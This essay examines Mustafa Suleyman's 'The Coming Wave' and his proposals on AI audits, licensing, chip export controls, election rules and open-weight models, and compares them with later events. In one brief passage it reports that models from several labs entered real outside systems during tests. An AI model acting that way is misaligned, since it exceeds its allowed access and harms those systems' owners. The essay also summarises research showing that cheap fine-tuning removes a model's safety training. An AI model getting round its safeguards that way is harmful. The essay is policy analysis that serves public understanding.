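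People do avoid frightening subjects, but applying the label to a particular sceptic doesn't show that the sceptic is wrong. Andrew Gregory, who called the book "ultimately unconvincing" in Raspberry Pi's magazine, expected AI to cause unemployment and unfairness but thought climate change was more likely to end civilisation. The New Statesman reviewer accepted that AI might help someone cause havoc with a virus, but worried that overstating its power would change how people think about themselves. Both reviewers disagree with Suleyman about probability and emphasis, and only evidence can settle those disagreements. Suleyman says he is open to refutation and would like nothing more than to be proven wrong.

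Suleyman accuses others of pessimism aversion, and Mitcham and Fuchs ask whether his own faith in global cooperation is an example of it. One could ask the same about his impatience with talk of extinction.

### Misuse and misalignment

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar write that anything like human-level general AI would pose containment problems "beyond anything else we've ever encountered", and that developers would have to solve alignment again for every sufficiently powerful system. In public, though, Suleyman emphasized misuse. He told 80,000 Hours that misuse was the near-term danger and that systems acting against human control were a concern for ten years later. He also thought it plausible that within two years an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business with only minor human oversight. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noticed a tension between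 these views, since a system that can do that already has a good deal of autonomy.

As late as December 2025, Suleyman told Bloomberg that he saw no indication of AI systems "operating autonomously". In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. These incidents involved no malicious user and no superintelligence, so they fit neither the misuse he wanted policymakers to worry about first nor the distant danger he thought could wait.

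## What did he want done about competition and regulation, and what has happened since?

Suleyman and Bhaskar end *The Coming Wave* with ten steps toward containment. They picture the steps as concentric circles, with the engineers who build the technology at the centre and the public on the outside.

1. Technical safety: fund far more research on keeping AI and biotechnology under control, including a reliable off switch.
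2. Audits: let outsiders check that systems are as safe as their developers say.
3. Choke points: use scarce inputs, such as advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: bring critics into the work of building, and make builders responsible for safety.
5. Businesses: create companies that serve a public purpose as well as their shareholders.
6. Governments: build up expertise, license powerful systems and tax automation.
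7. Alliances: negotiate international limits, as states did for nuclear weapons.
8. Culture: get engineers to share their failures so that others can learn from them.
9. Movements: organise public pressure for all of this.
10. Coherence: make the other nine steps reinforce one another.

Most of these are too broad to check. Mitcham and Fuchs also note that Suleyman keeps writing about what "we" must do, while admitting that no group capable of doing it exists yet. But outside audits, licensing, chip controls and limits on the open release of models are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

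As part of the first step, the book recommends that companies spend 20% of their research budgets on safety. Suleyman told the Economic Club of New York in October 2023 that this should be compulsory and audited. In December 2025, when he was running Microsoft AI, a host of the Moonshots Podcast (2025) asked whether he was putting a lot of energy, computing and staff into safety. He answered, "not as much as we should".

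### Competition between companies and between countries

Suleyman expected companies and states to keep building more powerful AI whatever any one of them did. He told 80,000 Hours that the main threat was the spread of that power to many people, but that concentrated power was "equally bad" because it invites authoritarianism.

He called American controls on chip exports a "declaration of economic war" on China, and thought Americans showed little empathy about how much they were interfering with another country's development. He also expected the controls to work, telling the Economic Club that China was struggling to train a GPT-4 and would not be able to train a GPT-5. He still saw room for cooperation on biology, since an engineered pathogen would threaten both countries. The West could, for example, share its methods for stopping chatbots from coaching someone through making anthrax.

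In August 2023 Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer published a plan for international cooperation, *The AI Power Paradox*, in Foreign Affairs. They argued that governments could not regulate AI alone because companies control the technology, and that companies should therefore take part in the negotiations. They proposed a scientific panel to establish the facts, modelled on the one for climate change, and an arrangement between the United States and China to monitor chips and data centres much as inspectors monitor weapons. Another body, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would respond when AI threatened to cause disruption across borders. The United Nations voted to create a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Monitoring would require much more of governments, because they would have to let outsiders see strategically important equipment.

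Suleyman was himself competing in AI when he made these proposals. His company, Inflection, had raised $1.3 billion that June, even though the book called for "buying time, slowing down". When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him about the contradiction, Suleyman argued that others would build large models anyway and that taking part gave him influence. Inflection was one of seven companies at the White House that July, which he said let him push safety up the agenda. He also promised to step back from autonomy and self-improvement when that became necessary.

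The argument from influence is reasonable, but it depends on what the influence achieves, and the White House meeting produced only voluntary promises. His promise to step back needed a test for when to do so, and he didn't offer one. In December 2025 he said on the Moonshots podcast that Microsoft was moving to "a world of agents and companions" (agents are systems that carry out tasks for their users). He said he was "also an accelerationist", though he wanted firm limits on what AI could do.

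In the same interview he said of AI companies, "I'm not sure there's a race". He argued that a race has a finish line and a limited number of medals, whereas knowledge about AI spreads everywhere within a year or two. Yet he also said that companies were going "as fast as we possibly can" and were in "hyper competitive mode", and that many laboratories were "racing" to automate the improvement of their models. A month earlier, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) had covered the launch of his own superintelligence team.

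He has a point about the metaphor, but a company can neglect safety for fear of falling behind even if there is no finish line. If rivals catch up within a year or two, being first is worth less than it seems, and a company would lose less by slowing down. Suleyman did not draw that conclusion. He thought companies would coordinate "when the time comes", and that within 20 years every major power, including China, would see the sense in cooperating on safety. Ma (2025), in *Microsoft AI boss Suleyman opens up about his peers*, reports that he is in regular contact with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the people he would have to coordinate with.

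### Outside audits

When 80,000 Hours asked Suleyman which rules should become law, he put "scale audits" first, in which an auditor would establish how large a company's latest model was. His second choice was a framework for harmful capabilities, which would forbid models that make it easier for untrained people to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

Scale is fairly easy to check, because auditors can roughly estimate the computing used from the number of chips and the length of a training run. Suleyman disclosed that Inflection was running 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would have 22,000 by December 2023, and he wanted Google DeepMind to be as open. But scale is a poor guide to danger. He noted that developers could match GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with a model of about two billion parameters only three years later. Auditors therefore have to test what a model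 can do, which is harder because they may not think of the right test.

Suleyman had already seen one attempt at outside oversight fail. In 2019, after two years of work by him and others, Google appointed a board of outside advisers on AI ethics. It abandoned the board little more than a week after announcing it, after critics objected to one member's remarks about gay and transgender people. The board had no legal power and would have seen only what the company chose to show it, but Suleyman considered it a first step.

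In July 2023 Inflection, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including internal and external security testing of their models. In October Suleyman predicted an executive order within a month or two, and President Biden signed one 18 days later. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. This was close to a scale audit, except that companies reported on themselves. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Suleyman told Moonshots that the 2023 effort "got chucked out".

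Trump later adopted his own voluntary scheme. On 29 September 2026, he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Suleyman and Bremmer had wanted companies at the negotiating table, and in this case a company head, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, wrote the first draft. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg circulated the one-page text before a White House lunch and that it set no penalties or timeline.

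On 3 December, Trump's AI task force told six tech companies to each set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is still no penalty for missing the deadline.

Microsoft, where Suleyman now works, has not joined the Accord, a voluntary American version of the audits he wanted to make compulsory. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the lunch, but the signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business. Microsoft has accepted other voluntary rules, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. It is unclear how much say Suleyman had in the decision about the Accord.

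METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, had already examined models from two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. By late 2026 both companies had outside assessors working inside them. In 2023 Suleyman had worried that academic auditors would take what they learned to a competitor, and he preferred commercial security testers, who have a financial reason to keep secrets.

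These assessors can probably learn far more than a scale audit would. But they need the company's consent, and the companies that most need scrutiny can refuse. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to please it. Accountants have the same incentive, but the law requires public companies to have audits, and regulators can punish accountants who do them badly. Nobody has that power over the auditors due to start work under the Accord.

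### Licensing

Suleyman also wanted governments to license powerful AI, as they license aircraft. Unlike auditors, who report on what a company has already done, a licensing authority can refuse permission beforehand. According to Axios, he thought the reasoning behind export controls on China could also support limiting who develops the most powerful systems at home.

Suleyman told Axios that he would "rather we act too early and slow down some innovation". But he also said that companies would welcome government involvement once their models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of 2023. Under Inflection's plans, that meant about March 2025. The United States still has no such licence, and its AI task force may leave much of the regulation to the companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton,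 may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which Suleyman described in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* as probably the most ambitious AI legislation. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a licence to train them.

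Licensing appeals to companies that expect to receive a licence. Sam Altman proposed it to the US Senate in May 2023, and Microsoft endorsed it the same month. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* cites an English law of 1552 that required licences for alehouses, and describes a licence as first of all "an act of exclusion". A startup with few lawyers would find the process harder than Google would.

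Sarah Myers West, in AI Now Institute's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, instead feared a "superficial checkbox exercise" that lets companies carry on as before without real liability for harm. A badly designed licence could have both faults if it were expensive to obtain but required little of its holders.

Licensing AI is also harder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. Engineers know what loads a wing must bear and can test it, but there is no agreed test for showing that a general AI model is safe. A Moonshots host raised the related problem that car safety rules took most of a century to develop. Suleyman replied that companies now know their "social license to operate" depends on taking responsibility for the harm they cause. That may be true, but it is an argument for trusting companies, whereas in 2023 he wanted governments to decide.

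### Chips as a choke point

Very few companies can make the chips that frontier models need. According to Gervet's published notes on the book, Nvidia designs the chips and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with equipment from ASML in the Netherlands. A government that controls one step in this supply chain can slow everyone who depends on it.

Suleyman wanted to use that power to spread safety rules. *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'* (Gordon, 2023) reports that he proposed that the United States require every buyer of Nvidia chips to sign at least the White House commitments. This would have made a voluntary promise a condition of buying the chips, for foreign as well as American companies. If the United States also required buyers to sign the 2026 Accord, Microsoft would have to sign it, because it is one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

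Washington has instead used chips mainly to hold back China. In 2022 it barred Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips there, and Nvidia responded with a slower model, the H800. Suleyman estimated that the restriction slowed Chinese developers by 30% to 50%, but said they could simply buy more H800s. The Biden administration banned sales of the H800 to China too in October 2023. In December 2025 Trump loosened the controls, agreeing to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

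Smuggling weakens the controls further. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. That December the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Senators were still hearing testimony about smuggling in December 2026.

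China does seem to be short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the shortage has not kept Chinese models far behind. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still only months behind the best publicly available American ones.

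Suleyman was therefore wrong to think that China could not catch up with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. He had defined GPT-5 by the computing power it would need, and may have underestimated what developers could do with less. The controls may still have helped, since without them Chinese models might be level or ahead.

### Elections

Suleyman's simplest proposal was to ban AI from electioneering. He wanted a law against it, and he wanted large providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google to forbid it in their terms of service. He thought a chatbot should not say whom it would vote for, or even explain the difference between two candidates. He accepted that voters would lose some useful information but thought the ban was worth it.

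American regulators and companies took narrower steps. In January 2024, OpenAI barred developers from using its models to build applications for political campaigning. In February, after a fake recording of Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in a primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that automated calls with AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent.

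Research has since supported his worry about persuasion. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Americans talked, before the 2024 election, to chatbots that argued for one of the candidates. The bot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier studies found for political advertisements. But the researchers had instructed these bots to persuade. A rule could forbid such bots and still allow others that explain what the candidates propose, so the result doesn't justify a ban as broad as Suleyman's.

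He conceded that people would use freely available models for campaigning anyway, and hoped that a ban would at least create a taboo.

### Open release

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it after discovering a danger. Suleyman warned on Twitter in 2023 that "naive open source" would almost certainly cause a catastrophe in 20 years' time if left unchecked. He told 80,000 Hours that he was worried about models 100 to 10,000 times larger than those of the day, and that it was good that Meta had released Llama 2.

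His other forecasts imply a much shorter timeline. He expected developers to train models 1,000 times larger within three years, and open models to stay two to three years behind the frontier. If both forecasts held, an open model well within the range he considered dangerous would arrive by about 2029, not 2043.

The gap is much smaller than he expected. DeepSeek's R1 was an open-weight model, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones available to the public. They are probably further behind the newest closed models, because companies use these internally before releasing them. No open-weight model has caused a catastrophe of the kind he feared, though 17 of his 20 years remain. But if a company discovers a dangerous ability in its newest model, others may now have only months to prepare before anyone can download something similar.

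Suleyman told Moonshots that he "just got it wrong" about open models, because he had not expected the largest companies to give away models that cost so much to train. The mistake was expensive for Inflection, which had raised its money largely to build its own models. Once Llama was available, a newer company such as Perplexity could start for far less money. Suleyman therefore had a commercial reason to want limits on open release, and he admitted to 80,000 Hours that his position was "a bit of a total conflict of interest".

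He and Wiblin also disagreed about how easily someone could strip the safety training from a downloaded model. Suleyman thought it would be "pretty hard". Two months later Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), reported removing a model's safety training for less than $200. Later research gives more support to Suleyman's other suggestion, to remove dangerous material before training begins. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, and the resulting models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the subject afterward. They could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

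The American government has not followed his advice on open release. In July 2024 the Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting open models and recommended monitoring their risks. A year later, Trump's AI Action Plan encouraged them. An American ban would do little about Chinese models, which people can download from elsewhere. Suleyman acknowledges this problem in *The Coming Wave*. In a passage reproduced on P2P Foundation's page on technological containment, he accepts that limiting the spread of technology means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders".

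A ban would also hurt small companies at home and make independent research harder. The companies would lose the cheap models they build their products on and would depend on a few large suppliers. Because Meta had published Llama 2's weights, Lermen and his colleagues could show how easily the model's safeguards could be removed. With a closed model, outsiders can run that kind of test only if the developer lets them.
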